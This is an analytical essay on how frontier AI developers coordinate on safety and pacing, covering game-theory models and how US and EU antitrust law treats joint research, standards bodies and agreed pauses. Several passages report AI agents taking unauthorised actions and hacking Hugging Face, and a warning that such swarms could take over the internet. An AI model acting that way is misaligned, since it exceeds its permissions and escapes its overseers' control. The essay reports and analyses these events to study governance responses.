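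It is doubtful that the clause still has any force. OpenAI's website still carried it in June 2026, but in April the company had issued a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Euronews (2026) compared it with the charter and found that the new text does not mention stepping aside for anyone. Felstead adds that the charter never defines a value-aligned project or says how to tell that one is close.

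The clause may also be hard to apply because recent forecasts suggest that several developers are nearing its trigger at once. It applies when a rival comes close to AGI "before we do", and Amodei describes American developers as rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI need not step aside as long as it can say that it is just as close. Its current thinking also weighs against stepping aside. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that commercial competition helps to prevent a concentration of power, and putting two leading developers behind one project would reduce that competition and concentrate power.

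In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which since 2023 had committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its safety measures. The revision dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

Here the record fits the simple thesis better. Anthropic withdrew a demanding promise as the final prize came closer and the promise became more likely to bind. But the change also makes sense in game theory however distant the prize is. A developer can give its rivals a reason to pause by promising to pause only if they do, but not by promising to pause regardless. Anthropic had removed the unconditional promise but still had no conditional agreement with anyone else.

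### The turn to pacing

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI still disagreed about who should arrange a slowdown. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development, and would work with others on the systems a credible pause would need. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

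By the end of July, senior staff at rival AI developers had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories, all employees of AI developers, include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They warn that automated AI research could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace AI development deliberately.

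The statement's signatories ask for the means to slow down later, but commit neither themselves nor their employers to anything yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI helped shape the statement, so it was not purely a staff revolt.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate. He also wrote that he would like them to start designing the mechanisms for this without waiting for the government. In a stag hunt, a developer cooperates only if it thinks its rivals probably will. A public list of names can raise that estimate in a way that private worry can't, because every developer can see that its rivals' leading scientists share the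 worry, and knows that everyone else can see this too. The list changes much less if the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

Both companies had also interrupted some of their own work by then or soon afterwards. Altman said OpenAI had to pause model training because of the attack on Hugging Face, which it disclosed on July 21. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had halted training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning. The same article notes that neither company was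 stopping.

### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they could check whether the company was keeping its commitments. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

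The order is sensible because a limit on training does little good if a breach can stay hidden for a year, and an evaluator with an office and a company laptop might notice one within weeks. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceXAI, also welcomed the essay.

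Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks, and said it saw no need for an antitrust waiver (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The talks therefore began before the essay, probably in August, soon after the Hugging Face disclosure. On September 23, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

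The first step had begun by early December, when Anthropic had evaluators working inside the company. The second step had produced discussion but no announced limit on the developers' joint pace. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that in October Altman took his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and it predicted that agreement among the developers would be hard to reach. On the third step, Amodei welcomed a White House move to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which would let the countries exchange information but would not limit anyone's speed.

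On November 30 both companies separately published further proposals. Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast developers could use new models to improve the next ones. OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people." Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but an evolving limit restrains a developer only if someone else decides when to move it, and the two principles do not specify who would decide.

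### The planned standards body

The September talks also produced a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The plan is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan set out no enforcement powers.

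According to a Chinese-language account by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and specify how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which some of them consider short of resources. They also had not decided who would belong. Meta and many open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, would probably be left out of the first round of assessments and included later if their models became capable enough.

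The three developers did not originally want to set standards alone. The White House had drafted an order to create a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government took any further part.

A FINRA-style body could address several of the problems in the models. Common reporting rules would make a rival's silence easier to interpret, and certified auditors would shorten the detection lag. But brokers obey FINRA because American law requires most of them to join and the Securities and Exchange Commission backs its authority. A developer that disliked one of the new body's rulings could leave, unless customers, insurers or the government made membership worth keeping. Similar outside pressure distinguished the nuclear industry's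 inspectors from a voluntary club.

李 also reports the doubts of someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, who said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding a new organisation, which may do little about the underlying problem. Safety standards were already among the Forum's aims. The new authority will have added something if it makes one of its founders change or delay a release against that founder's wishes.

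### How much a six-week delay slows the race

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. This was Anthropic's largest act of restraint, and no incident prompted it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are seldom more than a few months apart.

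Lifland estimates a much smaller effect. In his group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Most of the work that leads to later models continues during the delay because Anthropic does not pause its research.

The two assessments measure different effects of the delay. For a developer with a three-month lead, releasing its next model six weeks late would use up about half the lead. That is a real commercial risk, and taking it gives rivals some reason to believe that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety. But two or three days is almost no extra time for safety research across the industry.

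As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. This may have more effect than a single late start, because it slows each round of improvement. If developers kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, in Lifland's model it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are uncertain, and they assume that the wait applies to every improvement in a model, however small.

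Until February, rivals could read in Anthropic's policy when the company promised to stop. Anthropic now decides case by case, as it did with the November delay. This lets it respond to what it finds but makes its restraint harder for rivals to rely on. A rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do next spring, and it can learn little about that from a delay that ends in January.

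### Why cooperation grew as the horizon shrank

The most direct explanation for developers' restraint is fear of the systems. Amodei gives this as his reason. He said that AI's contribution to its own development had sped up since the summer, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts this response, since a high enough hazard makes pacing attractive even to a developer whose rival keeps racing. On this view, shorter timelines encouraged restraint because the advances that brought the final prize closer also brought the danger closer.

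The incidents are a related but separate cause. They explain the timing well, since the employee statement, the training pauses and the three-company talks all came within weeks of the July disclosures. But they can't explain everything, because Anthropic asked for an option to pause on June 4, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei says no incident prompted the November delay.

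Having few leaders makes cooperation easier. If each rival is 80% likely to hold back, a developer with two rivals can expect both to do so 64% of the time, while one with four can expect all of them to do so only 41% of the time. This helps explain why the talks involved three companies, but not why they began in 2026, since the Frontier Model Forum had only four founders in 2023. That year, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that the most advanced efforts might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. The idea of joint pacing is therefore older than the alarm, and developers had three years to act on it.

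The companies also faced strong outside pressure. The US government had suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks in early summer and delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so both companies had reason to prefer predictable standards to sudden orders. An Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning shortly before the September essay. The standards body was partly a direct response to the White House's instruction to the three developers. But President Trump also dismissed fears about AI as a hoax, so the pressure was mixed.

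### The sceptics' reading

Statements in favour of slowing down may also have spread because they carry little risk. A leading developer loses nothing by asking the government to slow everyone equally, since it keeps its lead if the request succeeds and goes on as before if it fails. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. He expects the company to revise the proposals as soon as they get in its way. Its February change to the pausing commitment is a precedent.

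Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have authority because the government sends them and can impose fines. Embedded evaluators work in a developer's office at its invitation and earn a fraction of what its employees do, so he thinks they are likely either to want a job there or to be outmatched. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose the fraud at the energy company Enron.

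METR's work at Anthropic gives this objection some support, since the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. METR did publish the alarming conclusion that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. But Anthropic was about to sell shares and might not have minded investors hearing that, so the episode does not show that evaluators can publish something a developer badly wants to hide.

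Other facts suggest that the turn to pacing was more than talk. Moving 150 engineers, suspending new features and postponing a major training run all cost money. OpenAI said that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, and giving up a share sale during a boom could be expensive. But these costs are weak evidence of cooperation, because each company also gained something for itself. Better security protects a developer's own model from theft, and OpenAI may also have had financial reasons to delay going public.

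### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

All of these causes were at work in the same few months, at the same few companies, so the events so far can't separate them. They do predict different behaviour from here on:

| Main cause of the restraint | What developers would do next |
|---|---|
| Fear of their own systems | Slow internal research as well as releases, even where outsiders can't see it |
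| Shock at recent incidents | Relax after several quiet months |
| Outside pressure | Restrain what the public can see, and ease off when attention moves elsewhere |
| A small group of leaders | Admit new rivals to the group as they catch up, or abandon the effort |
| Statements that cost little | Rewrite a commitment the first time it would cost them a release or their lead |

Embedded evaluators are well placed to collect some of this evidence. They could record how much computing power a developer uses for capability research before and after it announces a slowdown, and whether it keeps to the 14-day wait after a rival's release. Comparing companies would also help. If the developers with the shortest internal timelines also show the most restraint, fear of the systems explains that restraint better than public pressure, which falls on all of them.

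The record is also less damaging to the simple thesis than it first appears. In the earlier worked example, shortening the horizon from ten years to two cuts the longest detection lag that can sustain cooperation from about three and a half years to 14 months. But most of what developers have done so far did not depend on the threat of retaliation, because they published papers they lost little by sharing or slowed down for reasons of their own. Where they do want to bind one another, they have started with evaluators and incident reports, as rivals with a short horizon should under the theory. None has yet accepted a joint limit on training that it would gain from breaking, which is the kind of agreement that should be hardest to keep if the thesis is right.

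The clearest test would come if progress slowed in 2027 and developers came to expect very powerful AI in the late 2030s, while their existing systems stayed as dangerous as before. If longer timelines encourage cooperation, as the simple thesis holds, developers would then sign more binding agreements, because they would have more years of dealings to protect. If fear of imminent danger has been holding the effort together, they would lose interest in pacing even though it would then be easiest to sustain.

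## How competition law treats each kind of safety cooperation

No leading developer has yet accepted a joint limit on training, and competition law may be one reason. It forbids rivals to make certain agreements about what they compete on, and AI developers compete on how capable their models are and how soon customers can use them. In the United States and Europe, developers can probably share most safety research lawfully if they are careful about what they exchange. An agreement to slow development, however, might be unlawful even if it made everyone safer.

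The law also affects how long a horizon developers need to sustain cooperation. If two developers sign a lawful contract to fund a joint research programme and one stops paying, the other can sue. Courts generally refuse to enforce unlawful agreements, so only the threat of retaliation holds them together, as with price-fixing cartels.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." The U.S. Supreme Court has said that this cannot be read literally, because every contract restrains someone. Courts therefore treat only unreasonable restraints as illegal.

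A breach of Section 1 requires an agreement between at least two independent parties. A developer that pauses training for its own reasons has not made such an agreement, even if the pause affects the market. But an agreement need not be in writing, and rivals can break the law by making one they never carry out (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

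Rivals often behave alike without agreeing to. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need more than parallel behaviour to bring a case. They might point to a meeting just before both companies changed course, or to a decision that would have made no sense for either company alone.

The payoffs of the race could therefore matter in court. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a developer is worse off if it pauses, whatever its rival does, so two simultaneous pauses suggest a deal. In a stag hunt, each developer has its own reason to pause once it expects the other to. Above the upper cutoff in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a developer would slow down even if its rival kept racing. Internal records showing that a developer feared its own systems would then help it prove that it had acted independently.

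A public offer is harder to classify. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) notes Anthropic's June 2026 statement that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If they did, a plaintiff could describe the offer and the response as an agreement. An old precedent for this is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), in which a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients and asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court inferred, without direct evidence, that they had agreed with one another.

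Asking the government to impose a slowdown is legally much safer. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying, even when rivals ask for laws that would reduce competition between them. The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government for help, so their statement is probably protected.

### Two ways to judge an agreement

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning a court condemns them once someone proves they exist, without asking whether they did any good. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually in this group. Felstead gives the example of two developers that set a minimum price for their safest models. It would be no defence that they meant to spend the extra money on safety research.

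Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can reply that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can then argue that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

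The U.S. Supreme Court leaves it to Congress to decide whether competition is good for the public in a particular industry, so judges applying the rule of reason do not decide that question. If joint testing makes models more reliable, customers get a better product, which counts in the developers' favour. A lower chance of a worldwide catastrophe is a far larger benefit, but it is not obviously a benefit to *competition*.

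The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, and the Justice Department can also prosecute crimes. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue as well, so developers could still be sued over an agreement the federal government supported. By September 2026, a rare agreement among big technology companies had led to a lawsuit, according to Euronews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026).

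### From publishing to common standards

Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most safety cooperation under the rule of reason. The table shows how the general principles apply to each kind of cooperation, though the details of a real arrangement could change the outcome.

| Kind of cooperation | Probable treatment in the United States | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing results | Lawful, since a developer can publish without agreeing with anyone | An understanding about what to keep back |
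| Exchanging incident and threat information | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Reports that reveal prices, release dates or product plans |
| Testing each other's models | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Showing unreleased models to a rival's product staff |
| Joint research | Rule of reason, with extra protection from Congress | Limits on the partners' separate research |
| Common standards | Rule of reason, probably lawful if open and voluntary | Rules that shut out rivals or stop members from selling |
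| Agreed pacing | Possibly illegal per se | Binding commitments to hold back models |

Incident reports are mostly technical, so they are easier to defend than exchanges of sales figures. But a frank account of why a model misbehaved may also reveal what the next model can do and when it will be ready. Rivals who know one another's launch dates can compete less hard without discussing it. Developers could reduce this risk by removing dates and product details, or by reporting to an independent body that passes on only a description of the fault.

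In 2015, Congress passed an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cybersecurity threats. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the exemption's wording already covers some AI safety research. Because the exemption concerns threats to information systems, it would more easily cover information about an attempt to steal a model than the discovery that a model deceives its testers.

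Testing a rival's model before release raises the same problem as a frank incident report, because the testers see an unreleased product. The model's developer could admit only testers who do no product work and forbid them to discuss the model with colleagues who do. Using an outside evaluator would be simpler, but the developers would learn less from one another.

The main concern about joint research is that partners will use it to do less research overall. That concern is reasonable for work that stays private, but in the earlier spillover model, joint budgets increase research when most of the knowledge leaks. Joint work on general safety research should therefore be easier to defend than joint work on a product feature.

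Standards help customers compare products, but rivals can also use them to exclude a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to attend a fire-safety association's meeting and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit, which failed by four votes. The Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws applied, even though the association was writing a safety code. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be easier to defend if smaller developers had a real say in its tests.

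What happens when a model fails a standard also matters. If the body publishes the score, customers can decide whether to use the model. If all the members promise not to release it, customers lose that choice, and the standard begins to resemble an agreed pause.

### The engineers who would not discuss prices

An agreed pause is the hardest case because it is, on its face, a promise by competitors not to develop or sell something. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example of a per se violation. Developers would naturally argue that the pause protects the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a defence of this kind in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

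The Society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. Its code of ethics forbade members to give a client any price information until the client had chosen an engineer. The Society argued that engineers competing on price would cut corners in their designs and endanger the public. The trial court made no finding on whether this was true because it considered the question irrelevant.

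The Supreme Court agreed, calling the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." It said that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if companies make them badly, and that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Act. An industry that thinks competition is too dangerous has to ask Congress for an exemption.

An agreed pause poses a problem for AI developers because, like the engineers' rule, it produces safety by reducing competition. The Court pointed out that the rule could protect the public only if it kept prices up. Similarly, a pause gives safety research time to catch up only if it delays new models.

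The decision left individuals free to act on the same concerns. An engineer could decline to negotiate a price before understanding the job, and a client could pay more for quality. But the final order barred the Society from issuing any official statement that competitive bidding was unethical. An AI industry body that officially condemned racing, and expected its members to stop, could face a similar objection.

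The Court also left open the possibility of a narrower ethical rule against deceptively low bids. By analogy, a rule against hiding failed safety tests should be easier to defend than a rule against fast development, since customers can choose better products only when they know which are better.

### The argument from catastrophe

Felstead considers whether advanced AI differs in kind from engineering. The Court relied on customers' ability to choose safety, as a client can by paying for a safer bridge. But most of the people a runaway AI system might kill would not be its developer's customers, so they could not choose a safer model, and developers competing for customers have little commercial reason to protect them.

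The argument is reasonable, but a bridge collapse can also harm people who did not pay for the bridge. The Society had warned of danger to the public as well as to clients, and the Court was not persuaded. The AI case is stronger mainly because the harm could be much larger and irreversible. A judge could decide that this difference matters, but the 1978 opinion sets no threshold at which a danger becomes large enough to change the result.

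Developers may do better by arguing about which test applies. Courts apply the per se rule when long experience shows that a type of agreement almost always harms competition. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to apply it to limits on televised college football, because sports teams must agree on some rules to offer a competition. Developers could argue that judges have no experience of pauses triggered by safety tests, and that customers will not trust very powerful models without such pauses.

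The colleges still lost because their limits failed under the rule of reason. AI developers that avoided the per se rule would likewise still have to present evidence that the pause helped competition.

This favours short pauses with a specific purpose. Suppose several developers discover that they all rely on software with a fault that lets attackers take over their models. If they agree to withhold the affected models for two weeks while they repair it, the agreement resembles a joint product recall, and customers get a better product. The benefit to customers is much harder to identify if the developers agree to halve the growth of capabilities for three years, yet only the longer agreement would give safety research substantial time to catch up.

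### Four ways to arrange a pause

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out the most detailed plan. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing that model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would receive a warning and take the same steps. They would all resume only when the models met a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the test that triggered the pause.

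They describe four versions. The legal assessments below follow Felstead:

| Version | What makes developers comply | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Low, because each developer decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties, and an independent arbitrator | High, because the contract limits output |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with one auditor, which can stop and restart work | Uncertain, with an arguable case for the rule of reason |
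| Required pausing | A regulator with powers to investigate and fine | None from obeying the law |

Alaga and Schuett prefer the mutual auditor to a pausing agreement. They think the auditor might avoid the antitrust problem because each developer signs only with the auditor, though they say they are not antitrust experts. Felstead is less optimistic because one developer's failed test would still stop another's work. *Interstate Circuit* supports this concern, since the film distributors had also dealt separately with a common partner. If every developer signs the auditor's contract knowing that its rivals have signed the same one, a court may treat these contracts as a single agreement.

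Felstead argues more broadly that the features that make a pause effective also prove that an agreement exists. Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes. These would be the terms of a contract if written down. Prompt warnings shorten the delay in detecting cheating in the calculations for repeated dealings, but in court they would show that developers relied on one another's conduct. Penalties reduce the gain from cheating in those calculations, but in court they would show that the developers had made a promise.

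Removing those features makes a pause legally safer but much less likely to happen. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead attributes this to each developer doubting that the others would follow.

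Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers make commitments independently, without discussing them, and avoid mentioning any plan to pause when they report a dangerous capability. This is sensible legal advice, but developers who follow it would miss the conversations that build trust in a stag hunt. Alaga and Schuett also advise against retaliating against developers that don't take part. A developer could still respond to a racing rival by racing again, since competing is lawful. But it would take a legal risk if it joined others in retaliating, for example by pressing cloud companies to refuse the rival computing power.

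### The statute for joint research

Joint research has had its own protection under antitrust law since 1984, when Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act. Supporters argued that the threat of antitrust suits was holding back American technology. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. It is now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

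Under the Act, courts must judge a contract to carry out a joint venture by the rule of reason, even if the venture's members have not told the government about it. The Act's broad definition of a joint venture covers theoretical work, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so a joint programme to develop tests for deception would probably qualify. Felstead points out that an informal exchange between two companies' researchers might not qualify, because the protection applies to people who make or perform a *contract*.

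Members gain more if they notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing. A plaintiff who then wins a suit over the disclosed activities can recover only actual losses, not three times that amount. Members that defeat a groundless suit can also recover their legal costs. Notification does not mean the government approves the project, and either agency can still challenge it.

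The Act's protection does not extend to agreements to slow AI development. Its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, and Felstead concludes that it does not cover a development pause. The definition also excludes most limits on members' other research. Five developers could therefore notify a joint project on safety tests, but including a promise to stop training large models in the same contract would not protect that promise.

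The Act also does not cover an agreement that requires members to share inventions they made outside the venture. If two developers promised to share every safety finding, the promise would fall outside the Act unless the findings came from their joint work. That would not make the promise illegal, but the ordinary antitrust rules, including triple damages, would apply.

The Act protects a standards body that follows open and balanced procedures, but not the companies taking part. A standards authority run by three leading developers (Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) might have trouble showing that its procedures were balanced. Even if it succeeded, the companies would still face the ordinary rules.

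### The European rules

American developers with European customers must also follow European competition law. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined 14 forms of AI cooperation under that law and concluded that carefully structured ones should not raise serious concerns. A company whose agreement breaks the rules can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and the agreement becomes void.

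Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. It also prohibits "concerted practices," in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competing, even without a binding agreement. Some agreements are unlawful because of their *object*, so the authorities need not prove a harmful effect. These include limits on output and exchanges of information that make rivals' behaviour more predictable. An incident report that revealed a launch date could therefore be a problem even without proof of harm.

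If a company adopts a pledge like OpenAI's promise to step aside, Hua and Belfield advise it not to approach rivals about making the same pledge. Each company could lawfully decide to make the pledge alone, but an understanding between them might count as an agreement as soon as they reached it, long before anyone had to act on the pledge.

Article 101(3) offers developers an exemption that American law does not clearly provide. An agreement is exempt if the parties show that it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, includes only indispensable restrictions, and leaves substantial competition in place. In theory, even an agreement with an anticompetitive object can qualify. Hua and Belfield treat safety improvements as benefits that can count toward the exemption.

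A joint research programme could meet all four conditions, since its members would still compete to build and sell models. An effective pause would have difficulty meeting the last condition, because it works only if all the leading developers take part, and that would leave little competition to build more capable models.

European judges have sometimes accepted the kind of professional rule that American judges rejected in the engineers' case. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice allowed the Dutch bar to forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the rule was reasonably necessary for the proper practice of law. But the bar had public regulatory powers that AI developers lack. The court also said in *European Superleague* (2023) that this reasoning does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition. A pause treated as a limit on output would probably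 be such an agreement.

### The European research exemption

Developers don't have to argue each condition of Article 101(3) if their project meets the standard terms in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023), which exempts many research and development agreements. All parties must have full access to the final results, for both further research and use in products. They may contribute unequal amounts, and one may compensate another, provided the payment is not so high that it blocks access.

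The exemption applies to competitors only if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25%. The leading developers together would exceed this threshold in most plausible markets for advanced AI. An agreement above the threshold is not unlawful for that reason, but the parties must assess it individually.

They might also avoid the limit, which applies only when the parties compete in products that the research could improve or replace. The European Commission's examples of research outside the limit are work not closely related to a specific product and work not yet aimed at a specific objective. A project on how neural networks represent goals would be more likely to qualify than one on a filter for chatbots. This kind of basic research also worked best in Japan's consortia, so the law favours projects that were already more likely to succeed.

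The exemption lasts for the whole research project. If the partners also exploit the results together, it continues for seven years after the first product reaches the market, according to Mondaq. That covers most of the timelines forecasters now consider likely. But the parties cannot add a promise to pause development, because a serious restriction, such as a limit on output, removes the exemption from the whole agreement, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new block exemption regulation and horizontal guidelines on research development agreements* explains. Developers should therefore keep joint research and any promise to slow down in separate contracts.

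The Commission issued new guidelines on cooperation between competitors alongside the regulation in 2023. These added a chapter on sustainability agreements, which treats joint standards leniently if they are open to everyone and leave companies free to exceed them. AI developers might argue that joint safety standards deserve similar treatment, though the Commission mainly had environmental and labour standards in mind.

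More recent statements by EU officials differ. In September 2026, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for pacing advanced models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The EU's antitrust chief has said that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Neither statement is legal guidance, and a developer that joined a pause because the president encouraged it would still need an exemption.

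### Carmakers who agreed not to do better

Competition authorities have reason to distrust rivals who cooperate on safety, because carmakers have twice been accused of using joint technical work to hold back pollution controls.

In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The companies had worked together on smog control since the 1950s and licensed their patents to one another without charge. The government alleged that they had used this arrangement to keep any of them from introducing better equipment before the others. In 1964, for example, they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices from outside suppliers, which made controls compulsory for the 1966 models, and the carmakers met that deadline with their own equipment.

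The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so the allegations never went to trial. The settlement, a court order called a consent decree, barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and restricted their exchange of confidential technology. They might have wanted such an agreement because pollution controls made cars more expensive, while most of the benefit went to people other than the buyer. Free licences also meant that a company could not gain much of a lead by inventing a better device. In an analysis of cross-licensing, Katz predicts less innovation in these circumstances.

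The European case is better established because the companies acknowledged their part in it. In July 2021, the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded on diesel emissions from 2009 to 2014. Their engineers met regularly to discuss a system that cleans exhaust gas by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. The companies could clean the gas better than the law required, but they agreed on tank sizes and refill distances, which assured each company that the others would not compete by exceeding the legal standard. BMW and Volkswagen paid fines of about €875 million in total, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

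The Commission accepted some of the engineers' cooperation, telling the companies that they could standardise the AdBlue filler neck, discuss the quality of the liquid and develop dosing software together. Those forms of cooperation left each company free to build a cleaner car. AI developers could judge their own agreements the same way. A shared minimum for safety testing leaves each developer free to test more thoroughly, unless there is also an understanding that nobody will go beyond the minimum.

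Both groups of carmakers expected to compete with one another for decades, which should have made their promises easier to keep. Expecting to compete for longer could also help AI developers keep an agreement to share safety research, but it could equally help them keep an unspoken agreement not to outspend one another on safety.

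## Whether antitrust risk deters safety work, and what would change it

Supporters of an antitrust exemption for AI safety work argue that developers would cooperate much more if their lawyers let them. If they are right, an exemption from Congress could increase cooperation more than a few extra years would. But if rivalry is the main obstacle, an exemption would change little and might protect the sort of collusion the carmakers practised.

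### What a lawsuit could cost

Antitrust risk can outweigh a developer's gain from joining a short joint delay. Suppose the delay would save the developer $200 million in expected losses from a disaster and cost it $50 million in sales, a net gain of $150 million. Suppose also that 50 million subscribers each pay it $240 a year, and that a court might find the delay had made a year's subscription worth 10% less. The subscribers' loss would be $1.2 billion, which American antitrust law triples to $3.6 billion in damages. A one-in-ten chance of that judgment costs the developer $360 million on average, more than it gains from the delay, so it should stay out.

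If the delay cost $250 million in sales, the developer would refuse regardless of what the law allowed. An exemption therefore makes a difference only when a developer would cooperate if not for the legal risk. The dispute is about how many such cases there are.

### The evidence that lawyers are the obstacle

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the fullest case that antitrust risk deters many AI developers from working together on safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested for years that antitrust concerns hinder work on security risks. Employees of leading developers often say in off-the-record meetings that in-house lawyers' worries are a central reason they do not work together more. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, predicted that without official guidance those lawyers were unlikely to allow much contact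 between ordinary employees of rival companies.

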